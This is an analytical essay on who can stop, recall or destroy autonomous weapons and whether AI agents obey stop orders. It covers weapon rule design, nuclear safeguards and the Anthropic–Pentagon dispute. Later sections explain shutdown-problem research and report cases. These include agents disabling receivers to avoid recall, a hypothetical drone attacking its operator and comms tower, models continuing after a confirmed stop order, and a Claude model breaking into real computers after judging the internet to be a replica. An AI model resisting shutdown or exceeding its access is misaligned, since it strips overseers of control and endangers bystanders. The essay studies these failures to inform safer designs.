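Nyagudi Musandu (2014), the Nairobi security analyst who wrote *Post-Westgate SWAT*, proposed that a weapon's software should decide when to attack, hold fire, disarm or self-destruct. He wrote no code for this protocol and reported no trials, but its rules are specific enough to show how stop conditions can interfere with each other.

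Each time the weapon senses a target, it creates what he calls a "codified key", a record of what the target seems to be, whether it is hostile, the time, the weapon's remaining fuel and ammunition, and other details. This key is unrelated to the secret keys that authenticate orders. The record then triggers one of 14 switching rules.

Four rules can lead to an attack. The weapon can carry out a pre-programmed strike, invite an operator to attack, respond to an aggressor, or attack something it has learned to recognise as hostile. Five rules stop it from attacking if the attack is forbidden, the target has surrendered, the weapon has detected its own mistake, a ceasefire has begun, or the record contains errors. One rule disarms the weapon and two make it self-destruct. The last two determine whether a new record overrides an earlier one or leaves it in force.

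If a record triggers more than one rule, the software detects a "Key Clash", waits for another record and cancels any triggered action it hasn't yet carried out. This is sensible if one rule calls for an attack and another forbids it, because the weapon then holds fire, but it works badly when the rules are meant to make a weapon safe.

Rule 5 disarms the weapon if it can no longer move or if people who aren't hostile capture it. Rule 6 destroys the weapon if it can no longer move. A robot stuck in a ditch therefore triggers both rules, and the conflict cancels both. The next record will show that the robot is still stuck, so the rules will cancel again and the robot will stay armed and intact. Rule 5 is ambiguous and may cover only immobility caused by non-combatants, but even then the rules conflict whenever a non-combatant immobilizes the robot.

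Two rules can cancel each other even when both call for self-destruction. Under rule 7, a weapon self-destructs if hostile forces have captured it. If they have also immobilised it, rule 6 calls for self-destruction too, but because two rules now apply, the protocol carries out neither. An enemy who knew this could disable a robot's wheels before seizing it and keep its software and secret keys.

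The ceasefire rule works "in conjunction with a command centre". Nyagudi gives the example of a robot whose clock shows that a ceasefire timetable has come into effect. A timetable loaded before launch would work under radio silence if the clock was right. If negotiators agreed the ceasefire after launch, someone would have to notify the robot, and jamming could block the message. If an enemy soldier fired at the robot after the ceasefire began, the rule on responding to aggressors would conflict with the ceasefire rule and the robot would hold fire, which is probably the right result in this case.

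The protocol is less clear about what happens if news of a ceasefire arrives after the robot has begun preparing an attack. Rule 13 would let the earlier decision stand, but rule 14 would cancel it if the attack wasn't finished. Nyagudi doesn't specify which rule the software should follow, so two engineers could follow the protocol and build robots that behave in opposite ways.

The rule on mistakes has a different weakness. In his example, a missile's software identifies its target as a man planting a roadside bomb, then corrects this to a toddler playing marbles, and the missile aborts. This could work if the missile gets a clearer view as it approaches. But if the picture is no better, the same software will probably make the same mistake again.

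Ranking the rules would prevent most of these conflicts. Rules for holding fire could outrank rules for attacking, so that a ceasefire always cancelled an unfinished attack. A stuck robot could disarm itself first, then self-destruct only if enemy forces had captured it and nobody else was close enough to be hurt. It would need a separate destruct charge that still worked after the main weapon was disarmed. Fourteen rules make only 91 pairs, so designers could check how every pair behaves before building anything.

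## Who may order a weapon to stop or destroy itself

An army has to decide who may order a weapon to stop, and they need not be the people who may order an attack. Ranking a robot's rules settles what it does when two conditions conflict, but not whose order it follows when people disagree. An operator may want a munition to continue its attack while a commander wants it to turn away, and an enemy may send an order in either person's name.

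A false order to attack can kill people, whereas a false order to stop usually only makes a mission fail. If a lieutenant mistakenly stops an attack on a real launcher, the army can try again later. This is a good reason to let more people stop an attack than start one. Some factories similarly let any worker press a machine's emergency stop but let only trained staff restart it. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Air Force's software safeguards for nuclear missiles make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

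However, an enemy may also try to steal a stop order. If 1,000 munitions obey the same self-destruct order, an enemy who obtains it can destroy them all with one transmission, perhaps an hour before an offensive. General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, opposed recall and self-destruct mechanisms on nuclear missiles for this reason. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes his warning that people with the right knowledge could use such a mechanism to "dud" the weapon.

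An army can reduce this risk by limiting what each order does and how many weapons it reaches. If an enemy forges an order telling one operator's three munitions to hold fire, the enemy gains a few minutes. A forged order that makes every air defence battery in a region hold fire may let a bombing raid through, and lifting the hold afterwards won't undo the damage.

### Requiring several people to agree

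Under a k-of-n rule, an order counts only if at least k of n authorised key holders issue it. Suppose three officers each hold a separate key. During a mission, each has a 1 per cent chance of issuing a false stop order through a mistake, a bribe or a stolen key. If a stop is needed, each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable.

If two of the three must agree, a false order gets through when exactly two officers issue one or when all three do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is

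3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The weapon misses a necessary order when at least two officers are unreachable, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The same method gives the results for the other rules:

| Officers who must agree | False stop order | Necessary stop order missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

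How many officers should have to agree depends on what the order does. Suppose one mission in 100 needs a stop order, and missing it does 1,000 units of harm. If the order holds fire and a false one does 1 unit of harm, false and missed orders together do an average of about 0.04 units of harm per mission when any one of three officers can give the order, and 0.28 units when two must agree. Now suppose the order destroys a whole fleet and a false one does 1,000 units of harm. The average harm is then about 30 units if one officer can give the order, 0.6 if two must agree and 2.7 if all three must. In this example, one officer should be able to hold fire, but two should have to agree to destroy the fleet.

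Getting another officer's agreement also takes time. In the earlier example of a diving munition, the abort took effect one second before impact, so if it had been delayed two seconds for a second approval, the munition would have killed whoever was in the car. One person acting alone must therefore be able to order a weapon to break off a single attack.

All these figures assume that the officers fail independently. If all three keys are on one computer network, and an intruder has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting into it, the chance of a false order rises from 0.03 to about 0.13 per cent under the two-officer rule, and a thousandfold, to 0.1 per cent, under the three-officer rule. Similarly, if all three officers depend on one satellite that has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that none of them can stop the weapon rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

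Insiders can also break the assumption without tampering with a computer. A colonel who can order two subordinates to use their keys can make a two-person decision alone, and three officers who read the same mistaken report may all make the same mistake. The key holders should therefore have different superiors, equipment and sources of information, although they will then take longer to agree.

### Locks and paired keys on nuclear weapons

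Around 1960, the physicist Harold Agnew visited a German airfield where an aircraft stood ready to take off with American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he took off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The United States found a better solution, the permissive action link, which is an electronic lock that prevents a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. Frankel explained in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that the lock separates having a weapon from having permission to use it. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons overseas in the 1960s, after its arsenal had grown to 20,000 weapons, but thousands of naval weapons still had none when Frankel wrote.

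The lock keeps the weapon unarmed until the code arrives, so an enemy gains little by jamming the signal or capturing the weapon. An army could use such a lock on a loitering munition by requiring a new code from headquarters before each mission. But once the munition is unlocked, headquarters can't use the lock to recall it.

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch also normally needs commands from two control centres, and therefore four officers. If only one centre sends a command, the crew of another can block it.

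None of this restrains the president, who alone can order an American nuclear attack and doesn't need anyone else to agree that it is wise. According to War on the Rocks, the system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before the president gives an order. The two-person rule helps ensure that the order is genuine.

### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

The safeguards also end when the missile leaves the ground. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to destroy a weapon launched by accident or without authorisation, or to make it harmless. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the United States had never built any way to do this. He searched archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the problem.

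Frankel proposed a "destructive action link", a radio receiver on each missile that would trigger its destruction. Satellites or radars would detect every launch and alert a control centre. If nobody had authorised the launch, the centre would send a secret code by satellite to destroy the missile and would tell the target country what was happening. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter on each satellite would be powerful enough to send the code.

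The harder problem was deciding who should hold the code. Frankel argued that only the people who can authorise a launch can define an unauthorised one, so at the top the same people must control both launch and destruction. At any lower level that cannot authorise a launch, separate people should launch missiles and destroy them. Otherwise a rogue crew would be in charge of stopping its own missile. If the president's authority to launch passed to a general during a war, the authority to destroy would pass too.

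Disarming the warhead would be cheaper than destroying it, but the target country would still see a missile on its radar and might retaliate before learning that it was harmless. Frankel therefore wanted the destruction to be visible to the other side. A swarm of autonomous weapons that disarms itself while flying towards an enemy raises a similar problem, because the enemy's commanders can't see that it is disarmed.

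The main objection was that spies could steal the codes. Frankel proposed long random codes that change periodically, with each missile field holding only those for its own missiles, so that a thief at one field could disarm only a small part of the force. Headquarters would be a more valuable target because it would hold more codes, so he suggested splitting each code among m centres, any n of which could reconstruct it. A spy would then have to break into n centres, and the system would lose a code only if more than m − n centres failed.

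Even this might not satisfy a president. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that the president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided on war, so that a stolen destruct code would be useless. He wanted to keep the second code high in the chain of command, so that a local crew couldn't use it to protect an unauthorised launch.

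The second code protects against theft, but it leaves no way to stop an authorised launch that turns out to be a mistake. Frankel accepted this for a deliberate war but not for a launch on warning, in which a country fires before the enemy's missiles arrive. In that case he wanted to keep the destruct receiver on for the roughly 20 minutes of flight, so that leaders could destroy the missiles if the warning was false.

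This extra time could also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel acknowledged that a president might "play chicken" with missiles he could still destroy, but thought forty years of nuclear history made this unrealistic. That history is weak evidence, because no American president in those years had a missile that could be destroyed after launch. Commanders of autonomous weapons may feel a milder temptation to launch on doubtful information because they expect to be able to recall the weapons later.

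The retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted also objected to the receiver because they thought it would make their missiles more complex and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more. If they had to choose, some preferred a system that could reverse a captain's action to one that could prevent it.

The United States never adopted the proposal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) noted that missiles still could not be recalled or retargeted after launch and had no self-destruct mechanism. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, revived the idea in 2024. They want a command channel that would let the president abort a strike, and argue that engineers can now protect it far better than in Power's time. Their best example is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly dismissed a satellite warning of an American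 attack. If he had passed it on and his superiors had retaliated, they might have discovered the mistake within minutes, while the missiles were still in flight.

Better cryptography answers only part of Power's objection, because it makes orders harder for outsiders to forge but doesn't stop an insider from revealing a key. The objection is stronger for nuclear missiles than for most autonomous weapons. A country that doubts its missiles will work may lose its deterrent, whereas an army that loses 100 of its 1,000 munitions to a stolen code can usually keep fighting. The army can limit the loss as Frankel proposed, by giving each weapon its own code and each control centre only some of the codes.

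### Operators, commanders and safety officers

The field operator is the obvious person to have the authority to stop a munition, because they see the pictures it sends and can act within seconds. An enemy may capture the operator and the control station together, but the damage will be small if the operator's key works only on the few weapons assigned to them and only for reversible orders.

A commander can know things that the operator doesn't, such as that a ceasefire has begun or that friendly troops have entered the area, and needs to be able to stop many weapons at once. Commanders also have a stronger interest in completing the mission, so they may want to cancel an operator's stop. If they could do so immediately, the operator would have little independent power, but if they couldn't, one frightened or disloyal operator could block an attack that soldiers urgently need. A reasonable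 compromise is to let the stop take effect at once and require the commander to give a new, recorded permission before the attack resumes. The commander could take away the key of an operator who kept misusing it.

An independent safety officer would have no mission to complete. American rocket ranges use such officers, and Frankel separated launch from destruction for much the same reason. In an army, a safety officer could study reports from many units and notice that the same software was mistaking buses for launchers in every unit, a pattern that a single operator might miss. The officer could then order every weapon with that software to hold fire.

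But a range officer watches one rocket on a planned path, while an army's safety officer would have to watch hundreds of munitions with different missions, and might stop weapons that were protecting troops under attack. The officer should therefore be able to exempt some weapons, such as ships' defensive guns, from a general hold. Destroying the weapons would be too drastic for one person to order from a distance, so it should also require a commander's key.

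### Exporting states and the F-35

A country that sells a weapon may want to stop the buyer from using it, for example after a coup or against civilians. Buyers have worried about this for decades. Roberto Gallo, head of Brazil's defence industry association, and the official Thiago Carneiro discuss the problem in an essay in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published by FUNAG, a foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry. They recall that Argentina used French Exocet missiles against British ships in 1982, although France had tried to deny it the technology. They suppose that in a similar war today, hidden switches would prevent the aircraft carrying the missiles from taking off.

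A kill switch can be hard to find because it could be in one electronic component among thousands, and the manufacturer of the whole weapon might not know about it. The message that triggers it can be as short as one bit. Gallo and Carneiro also warn that someone with hidden access could detonate a missile in its owner's bunker or make an autonomous weapon attack its owner's troops. Gallo's association represents companies that would gain if Brazil bought more weapons at home, and the essay offers no case in which an exporter has done this. But the concern is reasonable, because a secret command channel is a weakness no matter who installed it.

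In March 2025 the same worry arose over the F-35, an American stealth fighter that many allied countries fly. The United States had just suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, and some Europeans asked whether it could use a "kill switch" to ground the F-35s it had sold them. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that the kill switch was more than a rumour, but gave no technical evidence. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that no kill switch existed. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that anyone could control the aircraft remotely.

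There is no good public evidence of such a switch, although a buyer that can't inspect all the software can't rule one out. Even without one, the United States has considerable influence because most buyers depend on it for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If it withheld these, the aircraft could still fly at first but would become less effective over the following weeks and months.

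Withholding support is too slow to prevent a wrong attack, but it may deter a government from starting a war that the exporter opposes. An exporter could control the weapon more precisely with a licence that expires unless the exporter issues a new code every 90 days. Unlike a hidden switch, the licence would appear in the contract, and the weapon wouldn't need to accept remote commands from the exporter. But the exporter's government could still change its mind and disarm the buyer in the middle of a war. Countries that can afford to will probably prefer weapons whose software and keys they control.

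### The Anthropic case

A manufacturer may understand a fault in its software better than anyone in the army that uses it, which is a reason to let the manufacturer stop the weapon. The opposing argument is that a private company shouldn't be able to interrupt a military operation. American courts considered a similar issue in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's AI model Claude in military information systems. The dispute didn't concern an agent on board a weapon, but the judges had to consider whether a supplier's influence over its software amounts to a power to deny its use.

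Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. In early March, he determined that using Claude in military systems was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief that there were two supply chain risk designations under different laws, so it had to challenge them in separate courts.

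Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) details the Pentagon's reasons. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to alter Claude's safeguards and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Press reports in the court record linked the incident to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

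Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote kill switch. At a hearing in May, it argued that it could not control its models once the military had deployed them, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer also argued that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. The company viewed the supply-risk designation as punishment for disagreeing with the administration.

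The courts ruled differently on the two designations. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked one in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

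The two rulings can both stand because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble. It answered the point about a kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

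Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deliberately subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on how customers may use its product, because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority was right that a supplier can influence a model without a remote switch. If the supplier trains a new version to refuse certain tasks, that version will still refuse them on a computer with no link to the supplier. But this differs from the power to stop a weapon in flight. If the buyer controls the installed copy, the supplier can't change it during a mission, and the buyer can test a new version before installing it. Tests may miss some changes, which supports the government's concern, but this is also true of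 other suppliers' software. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and making contractors less certain of their position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Five weeks later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department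 of War*.

### What NSPM-11 says about suppliers

President Trump signed NSPM-11 while both cases were under way. The White House text directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

It is unclear whether the words about approval apply to the whole list or only to changes. If they apply only to changes, a manufacturer may never have the ability to disable such a system; otherwise, the government could approve a stop mechanism for the manufacturer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the more permissive reading, because it summarises the rule as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval.

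The difference would matter if a manufacturer discovered that an update had made its munitions mistake buses for launchers. Under the strict reading, the manufacturer could only warn the Pentagon and wait for officers to act. Under the permissive reading, the Pentagon could give the manufacturer a key that works only together with an officer's key, so the company couldn't interrupt a mission by itself. But the manufacturer's key would do little to speed up a stop, because the officer would still have to approve it. The key would be more useful if the officer could also stop the weapons alone, and the manufacturer could only propose a stop and show the evidence for it.

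The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if it needs a supplier for national security, but must report this to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), predicts that these policies will become contract requirements and interprets the termination clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The clause doesn't mention such limits, though they could count as preventing use.

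Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, thinks the Anthropic dispute raises two separate issues: who controls a system after delivery, and what the government may lawfully do with it. In his joint assessment with Horowitz, he writes that the memorandum gives the government control over delivered systems but doesn't settle who decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress to set the legal limits. Horowitz has a somewhat different emphasis and asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

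Nguyen's distinction is useful for weapons. A government has good reasons not to let a supplier switch off its munitions mid-battle, but they don't justify removing every outside limit on what it may attack. Laws, courts and legislators can set such limits without being able to switch the munitions off. However, they usually take months to act, so they can't replace an operator or safety officer who can stop an attack within seconds.

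NSPM-11 protects only American users. It doesn't require American companies to give foreign buyers the same protection, so an ally that wants assurance that nobody else can disable its weapons would have to negotiate for it.

### An international key holder

An international body could in principle stop both sides' weapons when a ceasefire begins. It would have no interest in either side's victory, and a single signal could reach munitions that their own commanders were slow to recall. But each government would have to trust the body with the power to disarm its forces during a war. If one side's spies obtained the body's keys, or its troops captured the control centre, that side could disable its enemy's weapons and keep fighting.

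Governments could reduce the danger by requiring two keys, one from the international body and one from the weapon's own command. But a command that refused to stop would withhold its key, so the body could coordinate a ceasefire that both sides wanted but couldn't enforce one. The body would have more power if weapons needed its regular permission to keep attacking. However, an enemy could then disarm them by jamming the signal, and few governments would accept this arrangement.

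A more modest arrangement would let outsiders relay and record stop orders but not issue them. Frankel suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union could jointly launch the satellites that relayed destruct codes. Each country would install its own sealed package of secret circuits, and they would share the cost of the satellites and rockets. In a ceasefire, the two sides could use a neutral relay that recorded when each recalled its weapons. If a munition then hit a town, investigators could check whether its commanders had sent the recall order.

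## Whether an AI agent will obey a stop order

A neutral relay could prove that commanders sent a recall, and an acknowledgement could prove that the recall reached the munition. But the munition must still carry out the order, and the agent on board may control that step. Simple software obeys because a programmer has written a rule that a stop order ends the attack. An agent that works out its own route to a goal might treat the order as an obstacle.

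### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build a capable agent that does its job but lets people turn it off, which is known as the shutdown problem. The agent they considered scores every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Whatever its goal, it nearly always has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can score more if it keeps running.

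Suppose a munition's agent scores 10 for destroying a launcher and 0 for anything else, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its operators will call off the attack. If it leaves its receiver on, its expected score is 7. If it can switch the receiver off for a 1-point penalty, its expected score rises to 9, so it switches the receiver off. The agent needs no survival instinct to do this. It may even have information that its operators would object, but their objection doesn't affect its score.

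Soares and colleagues proved that rewarding an agent for obeying a stop order can fail because the reward is too small or too large. With 4 points for obeying, leaving the receiver on is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, which is still less than 9. With 15 points, the agent would leave the receiver on, but a stop order would be worth more than the launcher, so the agent could gain by provoking one, perhaps by diving towards a bus until the operator called it off. Soares and colleagues also argued against simply penalising an agent for blocking orders, because it would still gain from any method of avoiding them that the penalty didn't cover.

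They then examined a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not people stop it. This agent has no reason to give up anything to prevent a stop order, but it also has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. If it controlled several smaller drones, it wouldn't accept even a slight delay to make sure they obeyed stop orders too.

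Indifference can also give an agent a reason to stop itself. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build a device that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent would then keep running only after heads, when it scores 10, and the adjustment would give it the same 10 points when the button stopped it. Its expected score would rise to 10, although the device doesn't affect the coin. Similarly, an agent on a weapon could gain by arranging its own shutdown whenever a mission was going badly.

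Soares and colleagues found no complete solution and noted that even a safe shutdown is hard to define. An agent running heavy machinery could endanger people nearby if it released the controls immediately, and a munition that cut its engine could fall on a house.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a capable agent may have goals besides its mission, such as respecting what people want. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on may do harm. Thorstad is arguing against claims that AI could cause a human catastrophe, and his point is fair for an agent that gives weight to human wishes. It is less reassuring about a munition whose designers scored it only on the targets it destroyed.

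Thorstad also criticises a newer remedy, training agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one simple game, an agent can press a button to get three extra moves and collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but an agent trained to be neutral would press it only half the time. He thinks this loss of performance may not be worth accepting if the original problem is smaller than people fear.

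### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give the agent a reason to accept a stop order. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure of U, the amount the human would gain or lose from a planned action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide.

Switching off is worth 0. A well-informed human will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. The expected values of the other two choices are therefore

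Act at once: E[U]

Defer: E[max(U, 0)]

Here E is the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and max(U, 0) is the larger of U and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off.

Suppose a munition's agent has found what looks like a launcher. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is one, in which case the attack is worth 10. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is a bus, in which case the attack is worth −40. The two choices are then worth

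Act at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5

Defer: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The agent gains 4 points by deferring because the operator will refuse the attack if the target is a bus. Deferring helps only if the refusal is evidence about whether the attack is a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast it with a lightning strike, which would also stop the robot but would not be evidence about its plan.

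The gain from deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a bus at 1 per cent, acting is worth 9.5 points and deferring 9.9. The game has no penalty for delay, but a real launcher may drive away while the agent waits. If the delay loses 1 point, the agent should still defer when it puts the chance of a bus at 10 per cent, but not at 1 per cent. An agent that is wrongly confident is therefore unlikely to ask the operator who could correct it.

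*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons an agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people actually want.

The human may also lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that deletes files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system gains 3 points on that system and loses 1 on the new one, while code for the new system gains 5 on that system and loses 5 on the old one.

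If the assistant always asks permission but can't describe its code, the user should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average gain of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average gain rises to 1.75 points. The best policy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues found that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human. A weapon's reporting channel can rarely carry that much. They also showed that the optimal policy for an agent with a limited channel can be to defer less than it would with no channel, so better reports do not automatically make an agent more obedient.

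### When the link fails or the operator is wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the human's decision always reaches the robot. The following extension to a failing link is an illustration and is not part of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper. Suppose the exchange with the operator fails with probability q, and the munition follows one of the cautious rules for silence, which is to hold fire. Deferring is then worth

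9(1 − q)

Acting at once is still worth 5, so deferring becomes the worse choice once q exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44. If half of all exchanges fail, deferring is worth only 4.5, and the agent's expected score is higher if it attacks without permission. An enemy who jammed the link to protect the launcher could therefore make an attack more likely.

Letting the munition attack when it receives no answer would remove this incentive. Deferring would be worth 9 − 4q, which never falls below 5. But under complete jamming, one attack in ten would hit a bus. Designers could instead score an attack on a bus at −90 or worse. Acting at once would then be worth 0 or less, so the agent would have no reason to attack without permission, however bad the link was. This depends on the agent's estimate of the chance that the target is a bus, which may be wrong. A lock on the warhead, like the permissive action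 link, would be more reliable because it takes the choice away from the agent.

Operators also make mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the target is, deferring over a perfect link is worth 9 − 13e, which falls below 5 once e exceeds about 0.31. If the operator is wrong 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 7.7, and a link failure rate above about 35 per cent is enough to make acting the better choice.

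Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Their model of human error assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. That poorly describes an operator who has a blurred picture and six seconds to decide, and who may be wrong about a bus full of people. But an agent that is allowed to overrule unreliable operators can also misjudge a reliable one and overrule them. It is safer for the agent to obey a stop order even if the operator seems unreliable, because stopping usually means only a missed target.

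### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a real case of the shutdown problem to a conference in London. According to PolitiFact, he described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. In his account, training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the missiles, so it killed the operator when the operator refused permission. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him as saying that the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

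The test never took place. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a notice to its summary saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes his clarification: "We've never run that experiment".

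The story is therefore not evidence about any drone, but it does illustrate the weakness of penalties. The penalty for killing the operator discouraged only one way of avoiding a refusal. The drone would gain from destroying the tower only if it could attack whenever nobody told it not to. Requiring permission for every attack would remove that motive, because without the tower the drone couldn't attack anything unless it could forge the permission or bypass the lock.

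### The argument put to UN negotiators

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, brought the shutdown problem into the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They were responding to the negotiators' draft text of September 2024, which emphasised testing and human control. They argue that the draft wrongly assumes operators can always intervene, because an AI system may resist a shutdown that it treats as interference with its mission. In their example, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a confrontation has calmed down, but the system ignores the order because the recall contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs".

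They also argue that testing may not reveal such behaviour in advance. A system may behave well under supervision and differently in the field, or learn to score well on a measurement instead of achieving its purpose. For instance, a weapon tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire might attack building sites and fireworks.

The main reply is that the software in fielded weapons does not reason about its own shutdown. Colijn and Podar cite a paper by Soares and colleagues for the stop-button problem, but that paper accepts that simple agents are straightforward to shut down at the press of a button. The problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI. It has no knowledge that people can shut it down and no means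 of stopping them, so its goals do not affect whether they can. The same is true of software that keeps a drone pointed at a car. If that drone does not respond to an abort order, the likely cause is jamming or a programming error.

This is a good reply for most weapons now in use, but it doesn't cover all the systems companies are developing. Scout AI's mission planner was a large AI model, and such a model can reason about a stop order. Tests in 2025 and 2026, including those in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), found that most language models usually obey a clear order to stop, but some carry on with their task even after confirming that the order is genuine.

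In Colijn and Podar's example, even a simple program that doesn't reason about its survival could ignore the recall if its designers had ranked "defend at all costs" above it. The ranking that would fix Nyagudi's protocol would also solve this problem. For more capable agents, negotiators could require a separate circuit, which the agent cannot alter, to receive the stop order and disable the weapon.

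### Mistaking a real setting for an exercise

An agent can also do serious harm without disobeying anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had instructions to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

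In one incident, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the test environment shut the target down. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into neighbouring computers, which it took to be practice targets for other competitors but which belonged to unrelated organisations. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but this may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

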